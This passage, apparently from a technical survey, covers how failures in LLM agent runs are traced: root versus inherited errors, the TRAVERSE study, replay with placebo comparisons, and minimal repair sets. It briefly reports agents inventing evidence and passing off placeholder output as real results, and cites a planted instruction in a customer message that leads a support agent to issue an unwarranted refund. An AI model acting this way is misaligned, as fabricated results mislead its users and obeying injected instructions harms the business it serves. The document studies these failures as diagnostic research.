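Many steps in such a chain are carriers, which pass on a wrong value but are not errors themselves because they are not wrong on the evidence available to them. The calculating agent's correct subtraction in the Harrow Street run was a carrier. By contrast, the coding agent that misread the library version had already opened the configuration file, so its calls to the missing function were wrong on the evidence it had and count as inherited errors.

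*AudioProcessBench*, by contrast, counts a later step as a propagated error if its conclusion relies on an earlier wrong claim, even if the step adds no mistake of its own. It would count the correct subtraction as an error. Two equally careful teams using different conventions could report different numbers of errors from the same logs, so a published count means little unless the convention is stated.

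A step can also inherit one error and add another. Suppose the calculating agent had subtracted 1931 from 1964 and got 34. The wrong year came from the browsing agent, but the faulty arithmetic was new. Under the rule of Wang, Wu and colleagues, an investigator who finds the earlier cause excludes the later step, along with its arithmetic mistake. *FALAT* (2026), another method for tracing failures, keeps such steps as candidates under a label for errors that shift the run further off course. The label covers both new mistakes and old ones in a new form, so it does not show which kind a step contains.

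Most cases can be settled by asking whether the step used a wrong earlier result and whether it would still have been wrong with the correct one. A step that would still have been wrong contains a root error, even if it also inherited other errors. Where a step relied on several earlier errors, the record should link to each of them. *AudioProcessBench* allows one label per step and tells annotators to pick the most basic cause when several errors converge, which would leave out part of the explanation when a failure has joint causes.

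The table applies this procedure to the invented runs from the earlier sections.

| Run | Root errors | Inherited errors and carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Street bridge | Misread row (step 3) | Subtraction and submission (steps 4 and 5), both carriers |
| Library version | Misread file (step 4) | Calls to the missing function (steps 6, 7 and 8) |
| Double payment | Both approvals (steps 2 and 5) | None |
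| Grant application | Wrong number (step 3), expired certificate (step 7) | None |
| Cost estimate | All four misread price lists (steps 1 to 4) | None |

The double payment and the grant application each appear in this list as two root errors with no link between them, although the first is a joint-cause failure and the second is a redundant-cause failure. The list also doesn't show which corrections would have brought the cost estimate within its limit.

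### Root and inherited errors in the TRAVERSE study

Rahman and colleagues applied such labels on a large scale in September 2026. They analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on bioinformatics. From these they selected 1,423 for a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Two annotators labelled each run, and they agreed slightly better on whether it contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) than on where the first mistake was. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs still in dispute.

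For terminal and software tasks, the team also took labels for every step from two existing datasets, one of them by Li, Yao and colleagues, then checked and standardised them. A language model then sorted the 6,967 errors in these two domains into root and inherited ones. A second model's sorting agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.64, so the figures for root errors are less certain than those for errors in general.

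Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, were the most common type of mistake, at 45.1% of the total, but only 35% of them were root errors. Root errors made up 69% of reasoning mistakes, 74% of memory mistakes, and 75% of mistakes involving tools and the environment. A developer who ranked errors by frequency would start with faulty actions, even though most of them followed from earlier errors.

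Root errors accounted for 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Some of this decline follows from the definitions, since a run's first mistake cannot be inherited and first mistakes tend to come early. In the benchmark's failed terminal runs, the median position of the first mistake was step 7, and the median run length was 24 steps. Later mistakes also have more earlier ones that a judge could link them to. The total number of mistakes rose towards the end, so the falling share does not mean that agents made fewer new errors as they went on.

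Runs with at least one mistake had 6.4 wrong steps on average, with 7.5 in terminal tasks and 2.8 in software repairs. The shares for each type of mistake imply that roughly 45% of all mistakes were root errors, or nearly three per run. Agents may have repaired some of these, so not all of them necessarily caused a failure, but a list with only one root error per run would usually be incomplete.

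Rahman and colleagues believe that the first mistake usually decides the run and that catching it is the main way to make agents reliable. The evidence for this is much stronger for terminal tasks, where agents completed only 19% of tasks after a first mistake, than for software repairs, where they completed 72%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the recoveries in software tasks to failing tests and error messages, which exposed mistakes that the agents' own reasoning had missed. They also acknowledge that a single step number simplifies failures with several causes or no clear origin.

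### Failed runs without a marked mistake

The claim about first mistakes doesn't cover the 588 of 1,367 failed runs (43%) with no annotated first mistake. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in terminal tasks and 28% in bioinformatics.

The labels show only that annotators marked no step in these failed runs as wrong. That doesn't establish that the failures built up gradually, which is how Rahman and colleagues describe them. In the two domains with full step labels, the data divide all 2,416 runs into 1,088 with an error and 1,328 in which every step was correct. The data have no category for a run that failed through the combined effect of several weak but acceptable steps.

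Some of the 588 runs probably were accumulated failures, especially since needless reading does not count as an error. In others, the task may have been beyond the agent even though each choice was reasonable, the surrounding software may have failed, an annotator may have missed a mistake, or a faulty test may have rejected a good solution. Runs with a marked mistake can also contain a long series of small losses. The 43% is therefore not an estimate of how often failures accumulate. Estimating that would require measuring how the agent's chance of success changed during each run.

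### Why wrong steps cluster

Rahman and colleagues interpret the clustering of wrong steps as evidence that errors spread. An agent that relies on a wrong result will often go wrong again, and their judges classified more than half of all mistakes as inherited. But differences in task difficulty alone could produce equally strong clustering.

Suppose that 8 of every 100 runs involve a task the agent cannot handle, and that half of the steps in those runs are wrong. In the other 92 runs, one step in 100 is wrong. All runs have the same length, and within each run every step is independent of the one before, so no error causes another. The table gives the counts for 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps.

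| | Hard tasks | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step wrong | 400 | 92 | 492 |
| Both steps wrong | 200 | 1 | 201 |
| First step correct | 400 | 9,108 | 9,508 |
| Only the second step wrong | 200 | 91 | 291 |

In this example, 201 of the 492 steps that follow a wrong step are also wrong (40.9%), compared with 291 of the 9,508 that follow a correct step (3.1%). These rates nearly match the software-engineering figures of 40.4% and 3.0%. Yet a wrong step here predicts another only because it is a sign that the task is hard. The two percentages therefore cannot establish that one error causes the next, although the example does not show that errors in real runs are independent.

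Task difficulty varies widely in practice. Li, Yao and colleagues sorted their tasks into 340 categories. All five of their models could solve tasks in 66 categories, and none could in 65. Where no model succeeded, the agents failed in similar ways, by inventing evidence, presenting placeholder output as real results, or getting stuck in loops and stopping. Wrong steps would accumulate in such runs even if each new attempt were independent of the last.

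Li, Yao and colleagues' labelling method may have added to the clustering. Their annotators traced the chain of errors backwards from the failing test, which favours steps connected to one another. For the published benchmark, they also selected long runs with "clear failure cascades". Rahman and colleagues checked the labels they reused, but runs selected for chains of errors will show more chains than a random sample.

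The TRAVERSE study also shows how combining different tasks can mislead. In software engineering, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they noticed it. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time if they noticed it and 16% if they didn't. But when Rahman and colleagues combined the domains, agents that noticed their mistakes appeared less likely to recover, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happened because most of the noticing took place in terminal tasks, where recovery was rare.

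A fairer test of whether errors spread would compare steps at the same point in the same task, with and without an earlier mistake. Experiments that deliberately change an agent's past errors are a stronger test because they keep the task fixed.

### How often several independent errors reach the failure

In a November 2026 study, Wang, Wen and colleagues looked directly for independent faults in 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from a second collection of multi-agent logs. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each run in full and completed a form with 38 fields. It recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure and any second fault that arose independently and also contributed.

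The model found a second fault in 34 runs, or 36%. The second fault was a software fault in eight of these runs and another kind of fault in the other 26, or 27% of all runs. The form had room for only one additional fault, so the study does not show how many runs had three or more.

The study also gives a reason to start the list of errors before an agent begins the task. In ten runs, the faults began when the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The other agents could then reason well and still answer the wrong question, and an investigator who compared their steps only with the instructions they received would find nothing wrong.

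For the 88 Who&When runs, the researchers compared the step the model recorded as the origin of the failure with the step the dataset's human annotators labelled. They were the same step in 40 runs. In 37, the origin was earlier, typically because the plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. In the remaining 11, the origin was later. Most of the labelled steps in those runs were real errors that the agents had repaired, while a different error went uncorrected and led to the failure.

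The human label can still be right when the origin is earlier. The annotators looked for a step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and an agent may hold a mistaken assumption for several steps before acting on it. If the agent could still have checked the assumption at the labelled step, correcting either step might have been enough. The 11 later origins are more direct evidence against the labels, because a repaired error is less likely to explain the outcome.

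In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Such evidence is worth recording next to the error it contradicts, because it marks a later point where the agent could have recovered and may reveal a separate weakness in how the agent checks its work.

These results rest on the judgement of one language model. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not have people check its records, and they did not choose the runs at random. The model rated its confidence as high for 38 records and medium for most of the others.

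Other counts show that failed runs usually contain several errors, but they measure different things. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run. Apart from the one critical error in each run, 104 errors persisted to the end, about two per run, and some of those may have been inherited. Another 22 were never repaired but had no effect, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number.

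Of these figures, 27% comes closest to estimating how often a failure has several independent causes, at least for the kinds of task in Who&When. It does not separate joint-cause from redundant-cause failures, because Wang, Wen and colleagues judged from the logs that both faults had reached the outcome and did not rerun the agents to see whether correcting one fault would have prevented the failure.

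## Testing one step at a time by replay

Replay tests whether a listed error caused the failure. The investigator restores the run to a chosen step, changes something there and lets the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, the change may be the reason, but agents restarted from the same step often behave differently anyway. The investigator therefore needs to compare the result with what would have happened without the change.

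### The procedure

1. During the original run, save everything the agents need to resume at each step, including their conversation, their settings and the state of any files or databases.
2. Restore the run to the point just before the suspected step.
3. Change that step, for example by replacing a wrong command with a correct one.
4. Let the same agents continue to the end, and repeat this several times.
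5. Restore the same point again, leave the original step in place, and let the agents continue the same number of times.
6. Compare the two success rates.

Ma and colleagues restore a run by saving a checkpoint at every step and loading the one they need. SymTrace, a system described in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), instead restarts the agents from the beginning and answers each request they make to a language model or a tool with the recorded result. It checks every request against the record and stops at the first mismatch. Once it reaches the chosen step, the agents get live responses again.

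The agents' choices vary from run to run, so a few reruns give only a rough success rate. If three of five reruns succeed, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 23% to 88%. With thirty successes in fifty reruns, it narrows to between 46% and 72%. Shah reports a Wilson interval for the failure rate after each change and a bootstrap interval for the difference from the original run. The bootstrap interval comes from repeatedly redrawing the observed results at random.

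### Correcting a step or sampling it again

In AgenTracer, Zhang and colleagues insert a corrected action. The model that writes it receives the failed run, any error messages and the true solution, and must fix the local mistake without revealing the whole solution. This kind of replay tests whether a better action at that step could have made the run succeed.

Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay, can also insert an action, but in its main test the same agent decides again from the same situation, without being given a right answer. The test shows how often the agent would have avoided the failure if it had another chance at that step.

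The two tests can give different results for the same step. Suppose the coding agent that misread the library version makes that mistake every time it opens the file. Resampling the step never saves the run, but inserting the correct version does. Resampling may therefore have no effect because the agent is consistently wrong, which is a more serious problem for a developer than an occasional slip.

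Resampling can also show a large effect where there was no error. If an agent chooses between two equally promising archives and picks the one without the document it needs, resampling that choice makes the run succeed about half the time. The original choice was still reasonable given what the agent knew. Resampling measures how much the outcome depended on a decision, and the investigator has to judge separately whether the decision was wrong.

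A different weakness of inserted corrections is that they can give the agent extra information. If the replacement for a failed search includes the address of the right page, the run may succeed even if the search did not cause the original failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) limits this risk in a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The diagnosing model may replace only one tool call, and the software discards its free-text explanations, so it cannot pass advice to the agent.

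### Repairs and lucky second attempts

Luan and colleagues measured how often a second attempt succeeds by luck. They collected 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks and restarted each task from the beginning up to three times. At least one new attempt succeeded in 6.9% of cases. The agents did no better when asked to reflect on their failed answer (4.3%) or when given a critic's feedback (3.7%).

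Even these successful reruns did not always fix the original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the original run failed because the agents never obtained the weather data. In a rerun, the agents still had no data but gave the accepted answer of 30%, acknowledging that it came from general historical patterns.

The researchers then tried a targeted repair, in which rules and a language model checked each step for signs of trouble, such as a broken constraint or a repeated action. SymTrace restored the run to the suspicious step and added an instruction about the problem. This repaired 20.1% of the failures in a single attempt, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step without that information. The difference is too large to attribute to luck, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from choosing a better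 step and how much from giving better advice.

Replay also reproduced the original failure more reliably than a complete rerun, in 80.8% of attempts compared with 68.0%. The advantage grew to 26 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse at least nine recorded events. In 71% of cases it reused only two or three, because the target step came early.

A successful run can also fail when repeated. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. This is a problem for AgenTracer's second method of producing labelled failures, in which Zhang and colleagues corrupt one step of a successful run and let the system continue. If the run then fails, they label the corrupted step as the decisive error. But the run might have failed after a restart even without the corruption, so the label is justified only if the original run reliably succeeds from that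 point.

Canale and Soulis build the necessary comparison into their score. For a replacement action proposed at some step, they calculate:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Both rates come from five reruns starting at the same step. Canale and Soulis call the reruns with the original action a placebo, because the agent gets the same restart without the treatment. They tested 13 models on 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where an agent handles refunds, recalls and stock. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, though the differences between models were too small to rank them.

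The placebo made a large difference to the scores. Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which the agent succeeded at most once in five replays from its first irreversible action. Yet when they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The chance of recovery depends on where the replay starts, so the placebo replay has to start from the same step as the correction.

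In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found that the required email was missing or incomplete. The table shows what happened when different models proposed corrections.

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order record at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Issue a different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
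| Send a corrected email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The corrected email worked in every rerun. Reading the order record nine steps earlier also seems to have helped, although five reruns are too few to be sure. The different refund made the outcome worse. Nobody would have noticed this without the placebo, because a run that fails after a bad correction looks the same as one that would have failed anyway.

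### Effects that add up to too much

In the cost-estimate run, resampling favoured early steps because it also reran every later step. One of Shah's test cases shows how large this distortion can be. In it, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, as both did in the observed run, so this is a joint-cause failure. Shah gives the combined effect of the two steps as 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the probability that a resampled step goes wrong, so q = 0.3.

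Resampling step 1 also reruns step 2, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only step 2 leaves the error at step 1 in place, so the failure rate falls to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although resampling both steps lowers the failure rate by only 0.91. An irrelevant step before both of them would also have an effect of 0.91, because resampling it reruns the two steps that matter.

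Shah's rule is to name the latest step that could still have saved the run, which here is step 2. A step qualifies only if the confidence interval for its effect excludes zero.

The rule works well when a single decision commits the agent to failure. In another of Shah's examples, a message to a customer-support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the refund call or the confirmation has little effect because the agent has already made the decision. The rule selects the decision to refund, which is where a developer would want to intervene. In the two-step case, however, it leaves out an error that was just as necessary as the one it selects.

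Now suppose the run fails if either step goes wrong. This is a redundant-cause failure, and again both steps went wrong in the observed run. Resampling step 1 saves the run only if both steps go right, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Resampling step 2 has no effect, because the error at step 1 is enough to make the run fail. Under Shah's rule, all the blame therefore falls on step 1. A developer who fixed step 1 completely would still see 30% of runs fail because of step 2.

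The table compares these results with the effect of inserting a correct action and letting any later step run again.

| Change | Drop in failure rate, joint-cause failure | Drop in failure rate, redundant-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sample steps 1 and 2 again | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sample step 2 again | 0.70 | 0 |
| Correct step 1, sample step 2 again | 1 | 0.70 |
| Correct step 2 | 1 | 0 |

As with the double payment, inserting a correct action makes both errors in the joint-cause failure look fully responsible. In the redundant-cause failure, neither method detects the error at step 2 unless the investigator also corrects step 1.

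Shah tested the system on artificial models like this one, whose causes were known in advance. That is a sensible way to check the calculation, but it doesn't show how well the rule works on real runs, where effects may be small and reruns may be expensive.

In the cost-estimate run, the step that Shah's rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. If each misreading recurs with probability 0.5 when its step runs again, resampling from steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives success rates of 0.625, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Given enough reruns, the rule selects step 3. With only ten reruns per step, a simple 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four succeed. This happens 22% of the time for step 3 and 83% of the time for step 2, so the rule would usually select step 2. With 40 reruns per step, it would select step 3 more than 99% of the time.

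### Testing a hypothesis in each attempt

Ma and colleagues designed DoVer for runs that contain several attempts at the task. A language model splits the log wherever the agents make a new plan, then picks the step most likely to have caused the failure of each attempt. It writes a replacement for one of the coordinating agent's messages, which may be the plan or an instruction to another agent. DoVer restores the run to that message, inserts the replacement and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each attempt.

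Ma and colleagues count a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. Otherwise, a model checks whether the agents carried out the new instruction and whether they came closer to a solution, using up to five milestones from a human's solution to measure progress. If the agents followed the instruction in at least two reruns and made clear progress, the hypothesis is partly confirmed. If they followed it but made no clear progress, the hypothesis is refuted. All other cases are inconclusive.

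| Tasks | Attempts tested | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

DoVer turned 18 to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted about 30 to 60% of the hypotheses. It did better with MathChat, a team of math agents, on a set of grade-school problems called GSMPlus, where 49% of the edited attempts succeeded.

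Ma and colleagues do not report any replays without an edit, so some of these successes may be luck. For a rough comparison, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed failed MathChat runs on GSMPlus, though with other models. Leaving the original step in place rescued 42.1% of the failures and correcting it rescued 49.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. A large part of DoVer's 49% could therefore come from the second attempt alone. On GAIA tasks with Magentic-One, the agent team that Ma and colleagues used, unedited replays rescued only 2.7% of failures, so luck is a less likely explanation for DoVer's results there.

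Huang and colleagues' replays also cast doubt on judgements made from logs. The team corrected only errors that a language model had classed as not decisive. In four of their seven set-ups, replays with these corrections still turned 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failures into successes than unedited replays did, so some of these errors probably mattered. But a separate model wrote the corrections, and three of the four set-ups used multiple-choice questions, where a corrected message could easily bring the agents close to the answer.

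Some of DoVer's refuted hypotheses were wrong. In one run, the model's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. The agent opened it again as instructed, and the run still failed. But a correct hypothesis can fail the same test if another error is enough to cause the failure on its own. In the grant application, DoVer could count the hypothesis about the registration number as refuted, even though the number was wrong, because the expired certificate would still have led to rejection.

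Many results were inconclusive because the agent could not do what the new message asked. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same run, though they do not say how often. We would expect this in a joint-cause failure, but it can also happen when a run has a single root error that the agent still has a chance to catch later. A successful edit shows one place where the run could have been saved, and it is still worth looking for others.

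### Cost

Testing every step of a long run is expensive, because each replay continues from the chosen step to the end of the run. Replaying a 100-step run ten times from each step takes 50,500 steps, equal to 505 complete runs, and replaying the original action for comparison doubles that. Huang and colleagues limited themselves to 100 runs per set-up because replaying every run would have cost too much. An investigator can save money by testing only the steps on the list of errors, but will miss any error not on the list.

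*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a method for improving how agents manage the information they work with, uses a test that takes less compute. The test keeps the run fixed up to one decision, changes what the agent sees there, and compares the decisions it makes with and without the change. This can show that missing information led to a bad decision, but not that a better decision would have saved the run, because the run does not continue to the end.

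The software also has to support replay. The published Who&When logs contain the agents' messages but not the saved states needed to resume a run, so Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures. One engineer added checkpoints to a second agent framework in a few days, with about a thousand lines of code.

### Variation in the models and the restored state

Language models can respond differently to identical input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 responses to one prompt at this setting included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The responses differed because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the arithmetic. The differences disappeared when the lab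 used software that gives the same result for any batch size.

Most investigators don't control the servers that run their models, but they can measure how much the results vary when they replay a run unchanged. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends not reporting effects smaller than that variation. Shah found that a model run locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, repeated its responses exactly.

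The saved state can also be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested saved states in an environment whose tools fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of 24 did. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once they saved that position too, all 24 restored runs matched the original.

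Agreement among restored copies does not show that a replay matches the original run. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, even when all of them differed from the original. An investigator therefore has to compare a restored run with the original, and they found no replay method for agents that reports this comparison. The practical harm is less certain, because none of the differences changed the final result in their test and they did not measure how a language model would react to them.

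Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised the number to 68. Most of the mismatches were minor differences in text, such as the expiry details of a login token. When Liu and Lu compared only database changes and test results, 66 runs matched with the documented settings and 70 with the resets. But a live agent reads the printed output, so differences in it could change what the agent does.

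### Side effects

Replaying a recorded tool result shows the agent the same output again but does not repeat the tool's effects. Luan and colleagues give the example of a stored message confirming that a service has created an object. Returning that message during a replay does not create the object again, so a later step that looks for it will fail. The investigator must either safely repeat the original action or restore the service to its earlier state.

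The opposite mismatch occurs when an investigator corrects the log but leaves the damage in place. For example, the coding agent assumed it had entered a repository's folder when the command had failed. If someone edits the log to show that the command succeeded but doesn't change the agent's current folder, the agent will continue from a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the run to a point before the error, or changing the agent's history and the environment together.

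Some actions cannot be undone. In the double payment, an investigator can restore the company's records but cannot take back an invoice payment that has reached the supplier, and a careless replay could pay the invoice a third time. Shah uses simulated tools in place of real ones with side effects. Canale and Soulis replay refunds and emails only in a simulated business, where they can check that every recorded action produces exactly the same result before they change anything.

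## Finding the smallest sets of corrections that restore success

The grant application succeeds only if the investigator corrects both the registration number and the certificate in the same replay. Finding such repairs requires testing corrections in combination. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of candidate corrections, so the main difficulty is deciding which combinations to skip.

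### Minimal repair sets and repair families

A minimal repair set is a set of corrections that restores success, while no smaller part of it does. A run may have several such sets, which together form its repair family. The grant application's repair family is {{3, 7}}, where the inner braces enclose corrections that the investigator must make together. The double payment's is {{2}, {5}}, because either correction is enough. Repair families therefore distinguish these two runs, which look alike on a list of errors.

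| Run | Repair family | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Street bridge | {{3}} | The misread row |
| Double payment | {{2}, {5}} | Either approval |
| Grant application | {{3, 7}} | Both the number and the certificate |
| Six detours | 15 sets of two | Any two detours |

A set of corrections can be minimal even if another set has fewer members. Suppose correcting step 2 saves a run, and so does correcting steps 5 and 8 together, though correcting only step 5 or only step 8 does not. The family of minimal sets is then {{2}, {5, 8}}. *FALAT* defines its target as the set with the fewest steps, which here is {2}, so it leaves out a repair that may be easier to make. Its method then concentrates on single steps to match the benchmark's labels. Bonagiri and colleagues also look for minimal repairs, but they replace only one step at a time.

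An investigator cannot tell from a family alone whether one error led to another, so the labels for root and inherited errors are still needed. If the coding agent that misread the library version would have succeeded by heeding the error message at step 7, its family is {{4}, {7}}. The double payment's family has the same form, although the coding agent made only one root error.

Agents can behave differently from one replay to the next, so the investigator also has to decide how often a set of corrections must work. Li and colleagues, who built the four-agent team for arithmetic problems, replay each set r times and count it as restoring success if at least a fraction θ of the replays succeed. They include a set in the family if it meets this threshold and no smaller subset of it does, including the empty set, which is the unmodified run.

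### The family of the cost-estimate run

In the cost-estimate run, errors of 1, 2, 3 and 3 thousand euros add up to 9 thousand, and the limit is 5 thousand. A repair must therefore remove at least 4 thousand, which takes more than one correction because the largest error is 3 thousand. The table shows the total error that remains after correcting each pair while the other steps stay as they were.

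| Steps corrected | Error removed (thousand euros) | Error remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 6 | Fails |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | Passes |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 5 | Passes |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 | Passes |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 4 | Passes |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 3 | Passes |

Five of the six pairs succeed. Any larger set contains at least one of these five, so no larger set is minimal, and the family consists of the five pairs. Every repair includes the flooring at step 3 or the labour at step 4. Swapping the furniture and the wiring leaves the family unchanged, even though the wiring error is twice as large, because the family depends only on whether the estimate passes.

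The result changes if the later steps run again after a correction. If each later misreading recurs with probability 0.5, as before, correcting step 1 or step 2 alone succeeds 75% of the time. With a threshold of two thirds, each of these corrections counts as a repair, and the family becomes {{1}, {2}, {3, 4}}. With a threshold of 90%, no single correction qualifies, and the family is again the same five pairs, because each pair keeps the total within the limit even if every other misreading recurs. A high threshold excludes repairs that work only if the agent happens to do better when it reruns the later steps.

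### Minimal diagnoses

The idea of a minimal set of faults comes from work on diagnosing physical devices. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observed behaviour if all the others work. One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits and gives two wrong outputs. A fault in gate X1 alone could explain both. A fault in gate X2 could too, but only if one of two other gates had also failed. The circuit therefore has three diagnoses, one with a single gate and two with a pair of gates.

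Reiter found them using conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be working, given what the device did. He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict set. The same reasoning gives the family of the cost-estimate run, where a conflict set is a group of errors that cannot all remain if the estimate is to pass. The smallest conflict sets are {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, each adding up to 6. A repair must therefore include step 3 or step 4. If it includes step 3, it also needs step 1, 2 or 4 to cover {1, 2, 4}. If it includes step 4, it also needs step 1, 2 or 3 to cover {1, 2, 3}. These choices give the same five pairs once the duplicate, {3, 4}, is removed.

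Conflict sets can reduce the number of replays needed. If correcting steps 1 and 2 together fails, the two errors left in place form a conflict set, and every successful repair must correct at least one of them. This holds as long as adding a correction never turns a success into a failure.

Reiter assumed a complete description of how the components behave when they work, a fixed list of components that might fail, and a procedure for checking whether a set of assumptions is consistent with the observations. Nobody has such a description of a language model, so for agents, replay has to replace the consistency check. Replay takes much more computation and gives less certain answers. The list of errors replaces the list of components, and an error missing from it cannot appear in any repair set.

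### Delta debugging

Delta debugging needs only an automatic test, not a description of the system. Zeller and Hildebrandt used it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) to cut a failing input down to the part that causes the failure. The algorithm divides the input into pieces and tests each piece, then tests the input with each piece removed. If a smaller input still fails, the algorithm continues with that input. Otherwise, it divides the current input into finer pieces. When printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, the algorithm took 57 tests to reduce the page to a single line that still caused the crash.

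An investigator can reverse this procedure, starting with every correction in place and removing as many as possible while the run still succeeds. The cost-estimate run fails with only the first half of the corrections, {1, 2}, and succeeds with only the second half, {3, 4}. It fails when step 3 or step 4 is corrected alone, so the search stops at {3, 4} after four replays. This is only one of the run's five minimal repair sets.

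Zeller and Hildebrandt chose to report a single set because they considered it more efficient to fix one cause before looking for the next. They show how to search for further sets using a small program that crashes the GNU C compiler. The compiler has 31 relevant optimisation options, and switching them all on prevents the crash. Seven tests identified one option that prevented it. With that option removed from the list, seven more tests identified another, and switching on the remaining 29 together did not prevent the crash. The procedure found both alternatives because either option was enough on its own.

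The search works less well when repair sets overlap. After finding {3, 4} in the cost-estimate run, an investigator who removes both corrections from the list is left with steps 1 and 2, and correcting those two cannot save the run. If the first division had put steps 1 and 3 in one half, the search would have found {1, 3} and then {2, 4}, but missed the other three pairs.

Zeller's earlier paper, *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, sets out the assumptions behind such a search, which it uses to find the change that broke a program. In its simplest form, the search assumes that any combination containing a harmful set of changes fails, that only one set is responsible, and that every combination gives a clear test result. Applied to repairs, the first assumption means that an extra correction never spoils a successful run. Errors that offset each other violate this assumption.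 If an agent overestimates one item by €6,000 and underestimates another by €2,000, the estimate may pass with a total error of €4,000 but fail when correcting only the underestimate raises the error to €6,000.

Without such assumptions, being sure of finding the smallest set requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n changes. Zeller and Hildebrandt settle for a set from which no single change can be removed without losing the effect. Their algorithm needs at most n² + 3n tests to find one, and about 2 log₂ n in the best case. For 14 corrections, that is between about 8 and 238 tests.

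Using the order of events in an agent's run can reduce the number of checks needed. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes unnecessary edits from successful patches by coding agents. In one Linux kernel repair, only three of the 21 lines the agent had changed were needed. The method groups the edits made between one test and the next, tries removing whole groups, and only then examines single edits. It needed roughly half as many checks as delta debugging, because edits made at about the same time often depend on one another. The same grouping might help with failed runs, for example by testing all corrections to one attempt together, but Mathai and colleagues did not test that.

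### Graph-Constrained Joint Replay

A method that returns the whole family of smallest correction sets has to test far more sets. Li and colleagues reduce the number with Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, which uses a graph of the run. Each message or action is a node, and each link runs from a node to one that depends on it.

1. Discard every candidate that has no path to the failed result.
2. Replay the run unmodified to confirm that it still fails.
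3. Replace each remaining candidate, one at a time, with a correct version, and keep every replacement that restores success.
4. Replace candidates in pairs, skipping any pair that contains a successful single replacement.
5. Return all the successful singles and pairs.

The rule in step 4 excludes no minimal sets, because a pair containing a correction that succeeds alone cannot be minimal. A further restriction on pairs is riskier because it could exclude minimal ones. The method tests a pair only if the two candidates come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and both feed into a later step that combines several inputs. Two solvers whose results go to the same agent meet these conditions.

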